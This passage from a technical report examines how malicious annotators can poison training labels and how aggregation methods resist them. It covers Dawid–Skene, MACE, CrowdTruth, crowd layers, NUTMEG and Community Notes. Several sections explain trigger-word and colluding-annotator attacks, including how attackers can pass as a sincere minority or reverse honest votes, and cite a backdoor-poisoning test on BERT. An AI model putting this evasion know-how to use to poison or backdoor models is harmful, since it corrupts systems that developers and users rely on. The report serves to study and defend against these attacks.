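3. Use the error rates to estimate the true labels again, then return to step 2 until the numbers stop changing.

If q_n(c) is the estimated probability that item n has true label c, p(c) is how common that label is, and y_nr is the label from annotator r, the last two steps are

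π_r(c, l) = Σ_n q_n(c) [y_nr = l] / Σ_n q_n(c)

q_n(c) ∝ p(c) × Π_r π_r(c, y_nr)

The square bracket equals 1 if the annotator gave label l and 0 otherwise.

In the simplest case, two labels are equally common and each annotator has a single accuracy p. Multiplying the probabilities is then the same as adding up votes, each weighted by ln(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds that the annotator is right.

| Accuracy | Weight of her vote |
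|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −2.20 |

Suppose one annotator with an accuracy of 0.9 calls a comment hateful and three with an accuracy of 0.6 call it harmless. A majority vote would label the comment harmless, but weighting each vote by the log-odds of the annotator's accuracy gives a total of 2.20 − 1.22 = 0.98 in favour of "hateful", or a probability of 73%.

Under reliability weighting, an annotator who guesses has no influence, but one who is wrong 90% of the time is as informative as one who is right 90% of the time. When the annotator who is usually wrong answers "harmless", the calculation adds 2.20 to the score for "hateful". A lone saboteur who always lies therefore improves the gold labels, if the method has estimated her accuracy correctly.

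This kind of weighting also helps when people compare two items instead of labelling one. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) added simulated spammers to two datasets of such comparisons. Three methods that estimate each annotator's competence held up on both, while several that treat all annotators alike got much worse.

### When the attackers agree with each other

A consistent liar is informative only while honest annotators determine what the method treats as the truth. Suppose five annotators label 100 comments, half of which are hateful. Two are honest and right 90% of the time. The other three have agreed to always give the wrong label.

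The majority vote is wrong on all 100 comments. The liars always agree with it and the sincere annotators agree with it only 10% of the time, so the method gives the sincere annotators a weight of −2.20 and treats their correct labels as evidence for the wrong answer. Further rounds don't help, because the estimated labels and the estimated error rates are now consistent with each other. The result is worse than an ordinary majority vote in that the method also reports high confidence in its wrong labels.

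A developer can't tell from the labels alone which group is lying. If someone swapped the true label of every comment and adjusted every annotator's error rates to match, the model would fit the data exactly as well. To choose between the two versions, the developer has to either presume that most annotators are honest or include items with known answers.

Attackers who mislabel only certain texts can succeed without outnumbering the sincere annotators. Suppose an attacker is as accurate as a sincere annotator except on trigger texts, which make up 5% of the collection and which she always labels falsely. Her overall accuracy is 0.855 and her weight is 1.77, about four fifths of a sincere annotator's. If two such attackers join three sincere annotators, one of whom also mislabels a trigger text, the false label wins by 5.7 to 4.4. Weighting doesn't change the result, because the false label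 would also win an unweighted vote, by 3–2.

Fang and colleagues refined this attack by choosing the malicious workers' answers to increase the error on the items the attacker targeted while making these workers blend in with normal ones.

Models that describe each annotator with a table of error rates usually assume that an annotator's answer depends on the item only through its true label, as *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* explains. An attacker who reacts to a politician's name violates this assumption, because she labels two equally harmless comments differently if only one contains the name. A more detailed table would not solve this problem, but a per-annotator model that includes interactions between annotator and text can represent her behaviour, given enough labels.

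### Separating competence from spamming

Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, built a simpler model aimed at spammers. MACE stands for Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation. It assumes that annotator j gives the true label with probability θ_j, her competence. The rest of the time she is spamming, which means that she draws a label from a fixed personal distribution ξ_j without regard to the item. The probability that she gives label a when the true label is t is

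θ_j [a = t] + (1 − θ_j) ξ_j(a)

An annotator with a competence of 0.8 who otherwise picks one of two labels at random is right 90% of the time. An annotator who always clicks "harmless" has a competence of zero and a ξ_j with all its probability on "harmless".

MACE cannot represent a liar. Since θ_j can't be negative, the worst possible score means that a person's labels carry no information. MACE would therefore ignore the lone saboteur, where Dawid and Skene's method would exploit her. This is a disadvantage against one liar but an advantage against a colluding majority, because the sincere annotators would lose their influence without having their votes reversed. (The gold labels would be wrong either way.)

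Hovy and colleagues tested MACE on three language datasets with expert answers. The competence scores from its better version correlated at 0.90 or 0.91 with the share of items each person labelled correctly. The merged labels were only slightly more accurate than those from majority voting, because most annotators were good. Accuracy rose from 90% to 93% on one dataset and from 93% to 94% on another, and stayed at 99% on the third.

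MACE can also leave out items on which its estimate is uncertain. Without the least certain 10%, accuracy on the first two datasets reached at least 95% and 97%. Leaving items out suits someone building a small, clean dataset, but on a subjective task it would tend to remove the texts on which people sincerely disagree.

The team also simulated 20 annotators labelling 100 items, with ten answers per item. Good annotators were right 95% of the time, and the rest either guessed or always chose the first label. MACE recovered the correct labels with fewer good annotators than majority voting, though it did worse when the bad annotators always chose the first label than when they guessed. When bad annotators were in the majority, the version of MACE that had done best on real data did worse than the basic one, because its starting assumptions no longer held. None of the simulated annotators lied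 or chose a target.

### Scoring annotators by agreement

A developer can also score annotators without a model of the truth, simply by measuring how well each one agrees with the others. Cohen's kappa corrects the agreement between two people for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which two annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. Each annotator's score is the average of her kappa with every other annotator, and the developer removes the annotators with the lowest scores.

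Because kappa corrects for chance agreement, it can be low when one label dominates, even if annotators usually agree. If two people each mark 95% of comments harmless and agree on 93% of all comments, their kappa is only 0.26, because chance would produce 90.5% agreement. In Hovy and colleagues' tests, average kappa correlated with real accuracy at 0.70 and 0.80 on two datasets but only 0.13 on the third, where nearly everyone agreed on a few labels.

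Hovy and colleagues point out that filtering by agreement also has no natural stopping point. Removing the annotator who disagrees most always raises the average agreement of those who remain, whether or not she was a spammer, so rising agreement doesn't show that the data are getting better.

CrowdTruth tries to avoid punishing people for disagreeing about ambiguous items. In the second version, which Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018), in *CrowdTruth 2.0*, describe, a worker's quality score is the product of two kinds of agreement:

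WQS(i) = WUA(i) × WWA(i)

Worker-worker agreement (WWA) is a worker's average agreement with each other worker, and worker-unit agreement (WUA) is her agreement with the combined answers of everyone else. Both measures give less weight to items that people disagree about, and WWA also gives less weight to other workers with low quality scores. Because the scores depend on each other, the calculation starts with every quality score at 1 and repeats until the values settle.

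*Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers* (2021) gives the example of an item that 19 of 20 workers label A and one labels B. In the first round, 171 of the 190 pairs of workers agree, so the item's quality is 0.90 and the one worker's disagreement counts almost fully against her. If ten workers split five to five, only 20 of the 45 pairs agree, so the item's quality is 0.44 and disagreement counts about half as much against a worker.

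CrowdTruth therefore protects annotators who disagree about texts that also divide others. But if an annotator's experience leads her to object to a text that everyone else finds harmless, her score will fall just as an attacker's would.

### How well do these scores identify real spammers?

In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig and colleagues tested MACE, CrowdTruth and average kappa on their two datasets with known spammers. In DICES-350, 123 annotators, including 19 spammers, all rated the same 350 potentially harmful conversations on a three-point scale. In the other dataset, 207 workers on the crowdsourcing platform Amazon Mechanical Turk, including 40 spammers, used a seven-point scale to answer 16 survey questions about their opinions of the work.

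The researchers ranked the annotators by each method's score, removed the lowest scorers and counted how many people the method had classified correctly. About 85% of the annotators in DICES-350 and 81% in the survey were not spammers, so removing nobody classifies that many correctly. On DICES-350, MACE and kappa beat this baseline only when they removed fewer than 10% of the annotators, while CrowdTruth soon fell below it. On the survey, no method beat the baseline at any threshold, which means that at least half of the people removed were not spammers.

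Removing sincere people also distorted the data. Fleisig and colleagues compared each item's average rating after filtering with the average from the real non-spammers. They recommend removing fewer than 5% of annotators, because beyond that every method moved the averages further from those of the non-spammers. Five percent is about six people in DICES-350 and ten in the survey. Even if everyone removed were a spammer, more than two thirds of the spammers would remain.

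Most spammers were hard to find because their answers varied about as much as everyone else's. The minority who stood out gave unusually uniform answers, such as repeating the same rating, whereas filters often assume that spammers answer erratically.

To check this explanation, the team replaced the real spammers with simulated ones. All three methods performed well when the simulated spammers answered at random. When they always gave the dataset's most common answer, kappa and CrowdTruth failed on both datasets because the spammers agreed with many other annotators. MACE identified all of them on DICES-350 but failed on the survey, where most questions had the same most common answer, so the spammers looked perfectly competent.

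An attacker who wants a hate-speech filter to let hateful posts through can mark every post "not hateful", the most common label in many datasets. An agreement score may then rate the attacker above a careful annotator who sometimes disagrees with the majority.

The study is limited as evidence about sabotage because it covers two datasets, its spammer labels come from earlier quality checks that may contain mistakes, and none of its annotators is known to have attacked a model. A campaign that pushes labels in one direction might be easier to detect than ordinary spam, or harder if its members try to look normal. Fleisig and colleagues recommend also using evidence other than the labels, such as time spent on the task and test questions with unambiguous answers. An attacker can answer the test questions correctly, so these checks are better suited to catching spammers.

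### Learning the errors inside a neural network

The methods above usually clean the labels first and train the model afterwards. Rodrigues and Pereira (2017), in *Deep Learning from Crowds*, combined the two stages by adding a "crowd layer" to a neural network. The network first turns an item into a vector σ, which holds its estimated probability for each possible true label. Each annotator r has a matrix W_r that turns σ into a prediction of her label:

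predicted label from r = softmax(W_r σ)

The softmax function turns any list of numbers into probabilities. Training compares the prediction with the label the annotator gave and adjusts both W_r and the network. If she habitually labels cats as dogs, W_r comes to encode the habit, and her "dog" labels stop training the network to predict "dog" for pictures of cats. After training, the developer removes the crowd layer and uses σ as the answer for everybody.

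During training, this looks almost the same as a per-annotator model, but everything specific to an annotator has to work from σ. The model therefore makes the same prediction for a given annotator on any two pictures with the same σ. In the multi-task design, each annotator's output layer works from 768 numbers describing the text, so it can represent opinions that aren't just errors about a single truth.

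Rodrigues and Pereira warn that the crowd layer implicitly assumes random or adversarial annotators are not a vast majority. Its matrices start out as if each annotator reported the truth, so a large colluding group could presumably reverse them, as it can in Dawid and Skene's method.

Their experiments also provide the closest thing to a direct comparison, because they included a per-annotator model from *Who Said What* (2017). The model was developed for medical images and learns to predict each doctor's label separately. One version weights all the predicted labels equally, and another learns how much weight to give each modelled annotator. The first two columns of scores show accuracy and the third shows R², all in percent.

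| What the model learned from | Dogs and cats | LabelMe scenes | Movie ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, or the average for ratings | 71.4 | 76.7 | 31.5 |
| Labels merged by Dawid and Skene's method | 76.8 | 80.8 | – |
| Error rates estimated during training | 80.2 | 82.7 | 33.0 |
| Per-annotator outputs, equal weights | 79.0 | 81.9 | 26.8 |
| Per-annotator outputs, learned weights | 76.8 | 82.4 | 27.6 |
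| Crowd layer, best version | 80.3 | 83.2 | 39.3 |
| True labels | 84.9 | 90.0 | 46.0 |

On both sets of images, the per-annotator model with equal weights beat majority voting by a wide margin and came within about 1.3 points of the crowd layer. Rodrigues and Pereira attribute the remaining gap to people's habitual mistakes, which the per-annotator outputs reproduce and a vote over those outputs can't correct. On movie ratings, the per-annotator model did worse than simple averaging. The 137 workers rated only about 54 reviews each, which may have been too few to model them separately.

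These results are weak evidence about attacks. The five annotators for the dogs and cats were simulated. One guessed and another labelled 80% of cats as dogs, but none colluded or had a target. The scoring also favours methods that assume one true label, because every model had to predict one. On a subjective task, a sincere annotator's unusual opinion would count as an error. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that compares per-annotator models with filtering or reliability weighting under the same deliberate attack.

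### The same attack under each defence

The earlier example with one trigger word gives a rough comparison in place of an experiment. Half the texts contain the word, sincere annotators label every text 0, and attackers label the trigger texts 1. The table shows the prediction for a trigger text, so 0 means the defence worked. The per-annotator figures come from the shrinkage formula with λ = 5.

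| Defence | 30% attackers | 60% attackers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Filter that removes 5% of annotators, all of them attackers | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| Reliability weighting, one accuracy per annotator | 0 | 1 |
| Per-annotator model, sincere annotator with 45 labels on trigger texts | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Per-annotator model, person with no labels | 0.30 | 0.60 |

With 30% attackers, reliability weighting is the best defence. The attackers seem to be right half the time, so their votes get no weight, and even people who have never labelled anything get the right answer. With 60% attackers, it is the worst defence, because it turns a disputed label into a confident but false one for everybody. In both cases, the per-annotator model protects sincere people with a long history but not newcomers.

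The success at 30% depends on using one accuracy per annotator. With Dawid and Skene's full table of error rates, the calculation can go wrong even though the attackers are a minority. For example, with ten annotators, three of them attackers, and vote shares as the starting estimates, the estimated probability that a trigger text is truly a 1 rises from 0.30 to 0.72 after one round and to 0.98 after two. This happens because the sincere annotators answer 0 to everything, so their answers don't help to tell texts apart, while the attackers' answers match each other perfectly, which would be very unlikely if they were making independent mistakes.

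This is an extreme case, because the sincere annotators never use the label 1. If the collection also contained texts that they would label 1, their answers would show that they were paying attention, and the problem should shrink. But some emotions and kinds of abuse are so rare that a sincere annotator labels hardly any examples of them.

The defences also differ in ways that this example leaves out.

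| | Filtering | Reliability weighting | Per-annotator model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption about truth | Good annotators mostly agree | Each item has one hidden true label | Different people can have different right answers |
| What the developer loses | Every label from the people removed | Most of the influence of people who often disagree | Nothing in training, but merging can outvote minorities |
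| Threshold | The developer must choose a cut-off | None, unless she also removes people | None until she selects whose predictions count |
| Labels needed per annotator | Enough items in common with others | Enough to estimate a few error rates | Often a couple of hundred |
| Colluding attackers | Can get sincere people removed | Can reverse sincere people's votes | Can win a merged vote and influence shared parts |
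| User who has labelled nothing | Gets the same answer as everyone | Gets the same answer as everyone | Gets a shared prediction that attackers can move |
| Cost | Low, plus the labels thrown away | Low for merging alone | Little extra training, but a prediction for each person |

The choice between them depends mostly on whether each item is assumed to have one correct label. When annotators count objects or identify animals, a model that preserves every annotator's perspective also preserves their mistakes, so reliability weighting makes better use of the same labels. But when they judge insults, reliability weighting treats people with minority views as incompetent, even if they work carefully.

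### Combining the defences

A developer could combine personalisation with other defences, as Ferdinan and Kocoń suggest, at three points.

Before training, she could remove the few annotators with the strongest evidence against them, such as people who failed unambiguous test questions and gave the same answer throughout. The per-annotator model would then handle those she had missed. Fleisig and colleagues' results suggest keeping this filter small, but a small filter barely helps against a large attack, as the example above shows. It would help most against spam, which adds noise to the shared encoder. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) proposes a related first step that estimates a separate true label for each group of annotators.

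During training, she could limit how much any one label changes the shared parts of the model. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Data Poisoning in Text Classification with Differential Privacy*, tested a method of this kind on pooled classifiers. A model learns from each example through a gradient, a list of numbers that gives the direction and size of the change to its weights. The method shortens any gradient longer than a limit c and adds random noise:

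g ← g / max(1, ‖g‖/c), then add noise

A poisoned example tends to produce a large gradient because the model gives its label a low probability, so the limit on gradient size should affect it more than an ordinary example. In the test, attackers added a trigger phrase to fewer than 0.5% of the training texts and gave those texts false labels. In one of the best cases, the method cut the attack's success rate from 94.9% to 0.8% and lowered accuracy by half a point. It worked less well with BERT, where the attack succeeded between 31% and 45% of the time even with both the limit and added noise. Training took about 2.2 times as long.

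The method needs no information about who gave a label, so it also works when attackers open new accounts. But it protects only against a small number of bad examples, and one GoEmotions annotator supplies thousands of labels. The robust rules described earlier limit each person's total effect on the encoder, so they would probably work better for a per-annotator model.

After training, she could weight the modelled annotators when merging their predictions, as *Who Said What* does to reduce the influence of unreliable doctors. In Rodrigues and Pereira's tests, learned weights helped slightly on LabelMe scenes and movie ratings but lowered accuracy on dogs and cats by about two points. Weights fitted to majority labels would also favour any attackers who had corrupted those labels.

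Reliability weighting could instead supply the fallback prediction for people with no labels, where the per-annotator model is weakest. In the trigger-word example with 30% attackers, a newcomer's prediction would fall from 0.30 to 0, and sincere annotators with a long history would keep predictions based on their own labels. With 60% attackers, the same fallback would predict the attackers' answer for every newcomer.

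## Can malice be told apart from sincere disagreement?

Filters, reliability weights and selected panels all require a developer to decide whose labels should count. The developer doesn't need to know why a label is wrong if the task has right answers. On a subjective task, the developer wants to keep sincere minority opinions and discard malicious labels, but a sincere annotator and a malicious one can give an item the same label.

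### Identical labels from different motives

Malice is hard to tell apart from sincere disagreement because it is defined by motive. Suppose Carla, a dissenter, and Dora, a malicious annotator, give identical labels to the same 500 comments. Both mark every insult to a certain politician as harmless, but Dora privately finds the insults hateful. A method that uses only labels has to score the two annotators equally, so it cannot remove Dora without also removing Carla.

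Bayes' rule expresses this in terms of odds:

P(malicious | labels) / P(sincere | labels) = [P(labels | malicious) / P(labels | sincere)] × [P(malicious) / P(sincere)]

If malicious and sincere annotators are equally likely to produce these labels, the first fraction on the right equals 1, and the labels don't change the odds of malice.

Collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't help. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves this for the general problem of learning someone's preferences from past observations. If two possible worlds produce exactly the same data but require different actions, here keeping an annotator or removing her, a procedure that uses only the data must behave the same way in both. If it keeps her with probability q, it removes her with probability at most 1 − q, so it is wrong at least half the time in one of the worlds.

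Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, found a similar ambiguity in inferring people's goals from their behaviour. They describe a person by her goals and a "planner", the process that turns goals into actions. Reversing both leaves the behaviour unchanged. Carla and Dora are a rough example, since they hold opposite opinions and only Carla reports hers truthfully. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because the reversed explanation is about as simple as the original. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs assumptions that can't be derived from the observations. With annotators, the usual assumption is that most people answer sincerely.

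Some methods detect "adversaries" from labels alone, but they define the word statistically. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) applies it to annotators who deviate from Dawid and Skene's model. In principle, its method can cope with any number of adversaries as long as K² annotators are honest, where K is the number of possible labels, so a yes-or-no task needs only four honest annotators. *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman, 2017) likewise assumes that honest workers, even unreliable ones, follow a probabilistic model. But a sincere annotator who is stricter about insults to her own religion than about other insults also deviates from Dawid and Skene's model, so the 2021 method could count her as an adversary.

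The identifiability problem applies fully only when sincere people could plausibly have given the same labels. Ferdinan and Kocoń's simulated attackers marked texts containing the word "guy" as negative, which hardly anyone would do sincerely. An attacker who wants to be indistinguishable from a sincere annotator has to imitate a perspective that some people really hold, and her account then does no more damage than one more sincere person with that perspective would. The main danger is again that she opens many such accounts. Identity checks like Tournesol's can limit this even though they don't reveal anyone's motives.

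### Evidence beyond the labels

Other information is useful if malicious and sincere annotators produce it at different rates. The table lists five kinds that a developer could collect.

| Information | What it can reveal | Main cost | How an attacker could adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group membership | Whether people with a similar background share the opinion | Personal data, and enough labels from every group | Claim to belong to the group |
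| Written explanations | Whether the annotator had a reason for the label | Far more work per item | Write a plausible reason |
| Repeated items | Whether she answers consistently | Fewer labels for new items | Follow a fixed rule |
| Timing | Whether she had time to read, and whether accounts act together | Little money, but closer monitoring of workers | Slow down and spread the labels out |
| Account history | Whether her behaviour has changed | Lasting identities, and a disadvantage for newcomers | Label sincerely before attacking |

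Even a good signal can flag many innocent people when attackers are rare. Suppose a pool of 1,000 annotators contains 20 attackers and 150 dissenters, and a timing check flags 80% of the attackers, 10% of the dissenters and 1% of everyone else. The check would flag 16 attackers, 15 dissenters and about eight others, so a developer who removed everyone flagged would remove more sincere annotators than attackers.

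Repeated items help separate carelessness from conviction. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) divides the causes of a label into the item's shared meaning, the annotator's own interpretation of it, the item's difficulty, the annotator's general tendencies, and momentary influences such as tiredness. If an annotator labels the same item twice, a change in the answer points to a momentary influence. An attacker who follows a fixed rule gives the same answer both times, and so does a dissenter with firm opinions. Chew and colleagues also recommend recording the time spent on each task and the circumstances of the session. They warn that with few annotators or few repeated items, a statistical model can attribute a label to the wrong cause.

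An account's history can be useful even if it is only a rough guide to an annotator's reliability. *The Importance of Being Earnest in Crowdsourcing Systems* (2014) used estimates of workers' reputation to assign tasks, and found that even very inaccurate estimates could greatly improve results. However, one of the more advanced methods for combining their answers could perform extremely poorly when some workers were adversarial.

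### Asking annotators for their reasons

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) used written explanations to separate mistakes from valid differences in interpretation. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of statements and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. They could give a pair more than one label, and they produced 1,933 labels with reasons.

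At least a month later, the same four people saw all the anonymised labels and reasons, including their own, and judged whether each reason made sense for its label. The researchers counted a label for an item as valid if at least one person who had given it still accepted their own reason, and as an error if all of them rejected their own reasons.

In one pair of statements, the first gives a newspaper's price for preprints that "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the second gives a price of as much as $5. One annotator thought the second statement followed from the first, and another thought the two contradicted each other. Both later rejected their own reasons. The other two had answered "neither" because the text gives only a minimum price, and they stood by that answer. A majority vote among the original labels would have given the same result here, but the method can also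 keep a label that only one person chose.

The annotators approved 89% of their own reasons. Counting each distinct label once per item, 129 of 878 labels (15%) were errors. Removing these errors raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Items still had 1.5 valid labels on average, so much of the disagreement wasn't due to mistakes that the annotators themselves recognised.

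Chew and colleagues later analysed the same data. On ambiguous items, the odds that a label differed from the consensus were nine times higher than on other items, but the odds that the annotator later rejected their own label were about a third lower. (The measure of ambiguity was derived from the annotations, which probably inflates the first figure.) Disagreement with the consensus was therefore a poor guide to whether annotators had made a mistake by their own standards.

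Once reasons are available, other people can also help to find errors. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked all the labels by how likely they were to be errors, using several methods, and checked the 100 most suspicious from each. Ranking by the number of approvals from the other annotators found 47 errors. GPT-4, which also read the reasons, found 46. The best of three methods that learned from the labels without reading the reasons found about 24, and random selection would find about 15. Newer language models may do better than GPT-4, but more than half of the labels flagged by the best of these rankings were valid.

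The method's greater weakness against attacks is that it trusts each annotator to judge her own reasons. A careless annotator may admit a mistake, but an attacker would approve her false label again, and the method would count it as valid variation. Having the other annotators judge the reasons instead could expose an attacker whose reasons are weak, but it could also penalise a dissenter whose reasons don't persuade the majority. Colluding attackers could also approve each other's labels. None of the four annotators was known to be hostile, so the study didn't test any of this.

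Chew and colleagues also found that some pairs of annotators accepted each other's labels more often than their general habits would predict. This suggests the pairs shared an interpretation, but the researchers caution that it doesn't prove the interpretation is legitimate. Two people may agree because they use the same flawed shortcut or learned from the same training examples, and collusion would presumably produce the same pattern.

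Explanations also take a long time to collect. Each annotator spent about 26 hours on the labels and reasons and another 15 hours on the judgements, or about 20 minutes per item across the four of them. At that rate, the 58,011 texts in GoEmotions would take about 19,000 hours. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) asked annotators to write out the unstated parts of arguments in tweets. Five annotators and two validators took four months to process 1,482 tweets. Pastor and Oostdijk attribute some of the annotators' inconsistency to the complexity of the task, so asking for detailed reasons can also add noise.

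### One true label for each group

NUTMEG, a method that Ivey and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses group membership instead. It extends MACE, which treats disagreement with the inferred true label as spam, by allowing each group of annotators to have its own true label for an item. Suppose most older annotators find swearing offensive and most younger ones don't. If younger people are in the majority, MACE would lower the older annotators' competence scores, while NUTMEG can infer that the two groups have different standards.

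In the model, each item i has a true label T_ik for each group k, and every label is equally likely before any data is observed. Annotators answer or spam as in MACE, except that an annotator who answers properly gives her own group's true label, so T_ik replaces the single true label t in MACE's formula. Training estimates each group's true labels and each annotator's competence θ_j from the observed labels.

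Ivey and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, where they knew both the groups' opinions and how often each person spammed. They assigned 150 annotators at random to a majority group (80%) or a minority group (20%) and created 500 items with two possible labels. Each item received five labels. They varied the share of "divisive" items, on which the groups held opposite opinions, from 0 to 100%, and the average rate of spamming from 0 to 25%.

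NUTMEG's competence estimates correlated with the true values at 0.81 on average, compared with 0.58 for MACE. As the share of divisive items grew, MACE and the other conventional methods became worse at recovering the minority's opinions, while NUTMEG recovered most of them with little loss of accuracy for the majority. Its accuracy for the minority fell by 4.22% on average as spam rose from none to 25%.

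The results for the minority are fairly good given how few labels its members provided. With five randomly chosen annotators per item, about a third of the items would have no minority label, and about 40% would have only one. For items with no minority label, NUTMEG estimates the minority's opinion from other items that the majority labelled the same way.

A second simulation showed how much data small groups need. With 20% divisive items and 10% spam, NUTMEG needed five labels per item to recover the opinions of a minority of 45 annotators with 92% accuracy. Assuming that the minority always agreed with the majority would be right 80% of the time at best. With a minority of 15 annotators, reaching 92% accuracy would take more than 15 labels per item.

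The results on real data were mixed. Ivey and colleagues used POPQUORN, a dataset of offensiveness and politeness ratings that includes information about the annotators' backgrounds. They applied NUTMEG separately to groups defined by gender, age, race and education, then trained a model with one output layer per group. They measured how closely the model's predictions matched the distribution of labels from other members of the same groups.

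For politeness, the model trained on NUTMEG's labels did better than models trained on majority votes or MACE's labels, and better than a multi-task model trained on every annotator's labels. For offensiveness, the methods did not differ significantly. The comparison may have disadvantaged the multi-task model, because the test used people it had never modelled. Ivey and colleagues suggest that opinions about offensiveness may not have varied systematically between the groups they chose. If so, group membership would not help separate dissent from noise on that task.

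### How an attack could pass as a perspective

NUTMEG isn't designed to identify malice, as Ivey and colleagues use "spam" for any deviation from a group's true label, "adversarial or not". Their simulated spammers answered at random, whereas most real spammers in Fleisig and colleagues' spam-filtering study gave answers distributed much like everyone else's. The 4.22% drop therefore doesn't show how well NUTMEG would withstand an organised attack.

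A model that estimates a separate truth for each group of annotators would probably respond differently depending on how the attackers are grouped. A few attackers in a large group would disagree with its other members, and their competence scores would fall. If the attackers formed their own group, the model could fit their false labels perfectly by treating them as that group's truth, and the attackers would look highly competent. But their labels wouldn't directly change the estimated truth for any other group.

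A minority would be most at risk from attackers who falsely claim to belong to it, as with reserved seats on a jury. In the first simulation, the minority had about 30 members. If 31 attackers joined it, they would outnumber the sincere members while making up only 17% of all annotators. They could keep their competence scores high by labelling sincerely on everything except their target, and still control the group's estimated opinion there. NUTMEG would then output the attackers' answer as the minority's view.

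A developer could group annotators by how they label, which would avoid false claims and the need for personal data. Ivey and colleagues mention this option but didn't test it. But attackers who gave the same false labels would probably end up in the same group, as could happen with agreement-based clustering.

### Dissenters are also harder to predict

A developer who can't identify attackers might keep every annotator and rely on per-annotator models. Lowmanstone and colleagues' study of 46 datasets suggests that this would still serve dissenters worse than others.

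The researchers tested 15 algorithms, including five versions of the multi-task design and three simple averages. To measure how much an annotator disagreed with others, they calculated the share of other annotators who had rated each of her texts differently, then averaged these shares. They measured sparsity as the share of texts in the dataset that she hadn't labelled. Both measures used only the training data, and the test used labels that the models had not seen.

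They then estimated how each measure related to prediction error, comparing annotators only within the same dataset and algorithm. The error is the squared difference between predicted and actual ratings, divided by the square of the rating scale's range.

| An increase of one standard deviation in | Change in error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement with others | +0.025 | 0.016 to 0.033 |
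| Sparsity | +0.001 | −0.001 to 0.003 |

On a scale from 0 to 100, an increase of 0.025 adds 250 to the average squared error. If predictions were off by about 20 points for a typical annotator, they would be off by about 25 for one who dissented one standard deviation more. The relationship between error and disagreement held when the researchers left out any one family of algorithms, so it doesn't depend on the multi-task models or the simple averages alone.

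The confidence interval for the effect of sparsity includes only small values, so asking dissenters to label more might barely improve predictions for them. But the study compared annotators as they were, without adding or removing labels to see what would change. It also provides little evidence about newcomers, because every annotator had at least one label in the training data.

Some apparent dissenters may have been spammers. Lowmanstone and colleagues relied on the datasets' creators to ensure the ratings were sincere. Someone who answers at random often disagrees with others and can't be predicted well, so spam would strengthen the relationship they found. The study can't separate this effect from a failure to model sincere minority opinions.

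If at least part of the effect is due to sincere dissent, a filter based on agreement would tend to remove the sincere annotators who disagree most, and the per-annotator model would make its worst predictions for the dissenters who remained. An attacker who follows a simple rule could avoid both removal and poor predictions.

Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that dataset creators who want accurate models should write guidelines that increase agreement. Such guidelines can prevent misunderstandings, but strict ones can also suppress the judgements a developer wants to collect. Kraus and Kroll recount how researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, achieved high agreement in rating violence on television, but with rules that put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

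## What has Community Notes shown about modelling raters under attack?

A rating system can limit one-sided influence without deciding who is sincere. Community Notes, the fact-checking programme of the social network X, tries to do this on a large scale. It began in 2021 as Birdwatch, when X was still called Twitter. Contributors write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other contributors, called raters, mark each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. According to X, a note appears publicly under the post if enough contributors with different points of view rate it as helpful.

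Researchers call this bridging-based ranking, because it favours content that people on both sides of a divide approve of. *Bridging Systems* gives examples from recommender systems, collective response systems and facilitated group discussions. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) introduced the algorithm that X uses, and Meta has since adopted its core. X publishes both the code and the ratings, so outsiders can study how the system would behave under attack.

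By January 2025, raters had submitted 126.9 million ratings of 1.85 million notes. About 60% of the ratings were "helpful", but only 7.9% of the notes had helpful status.

### How the algorithm scores a note

The algorithm uses matrix factorisation, a technique from recommender systems (where HuBi-Medium's user vectors also come from). It describes each row and each column of a mostly empty table with a few numbers. Here the rows are raters, the columns are notes, and the predicted rating of note n by rater u is

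r̂_un = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n

A rating is 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. The global mean μ reflects how favourably people rate notes in general. The rater intercept i_u is high for lenient raters, and the note intercept i_n is high for notes that people like regardless of their own viewpoint.

The rater factor f_u and the note factor f_n are positions on a single scale of viewpoints. Their product raises the prediction if rater and note are on the same side and lowers it if they are on opposite sides. The scale emerges from who agrees with whom rather than being defined in advance. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) write in *Gaming Consensus* that it typically corresponds to political orientation.

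Training chooses all these numbers to minimise

Σ [ (r_un − r̂_un)² + λ_i(i_u² + i_n² + μ²) + λ_f(f_u² + f_n²) ]

where the sum covers the ratings that people actually gave. The terms with λ are penalties that keep the numbers small. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, give λ_i as 0.15 and λ_f as only 0.03. If a shared viewpoint and a good note would explain the same ratings equally well, training therefore leans towards the viewpoint.

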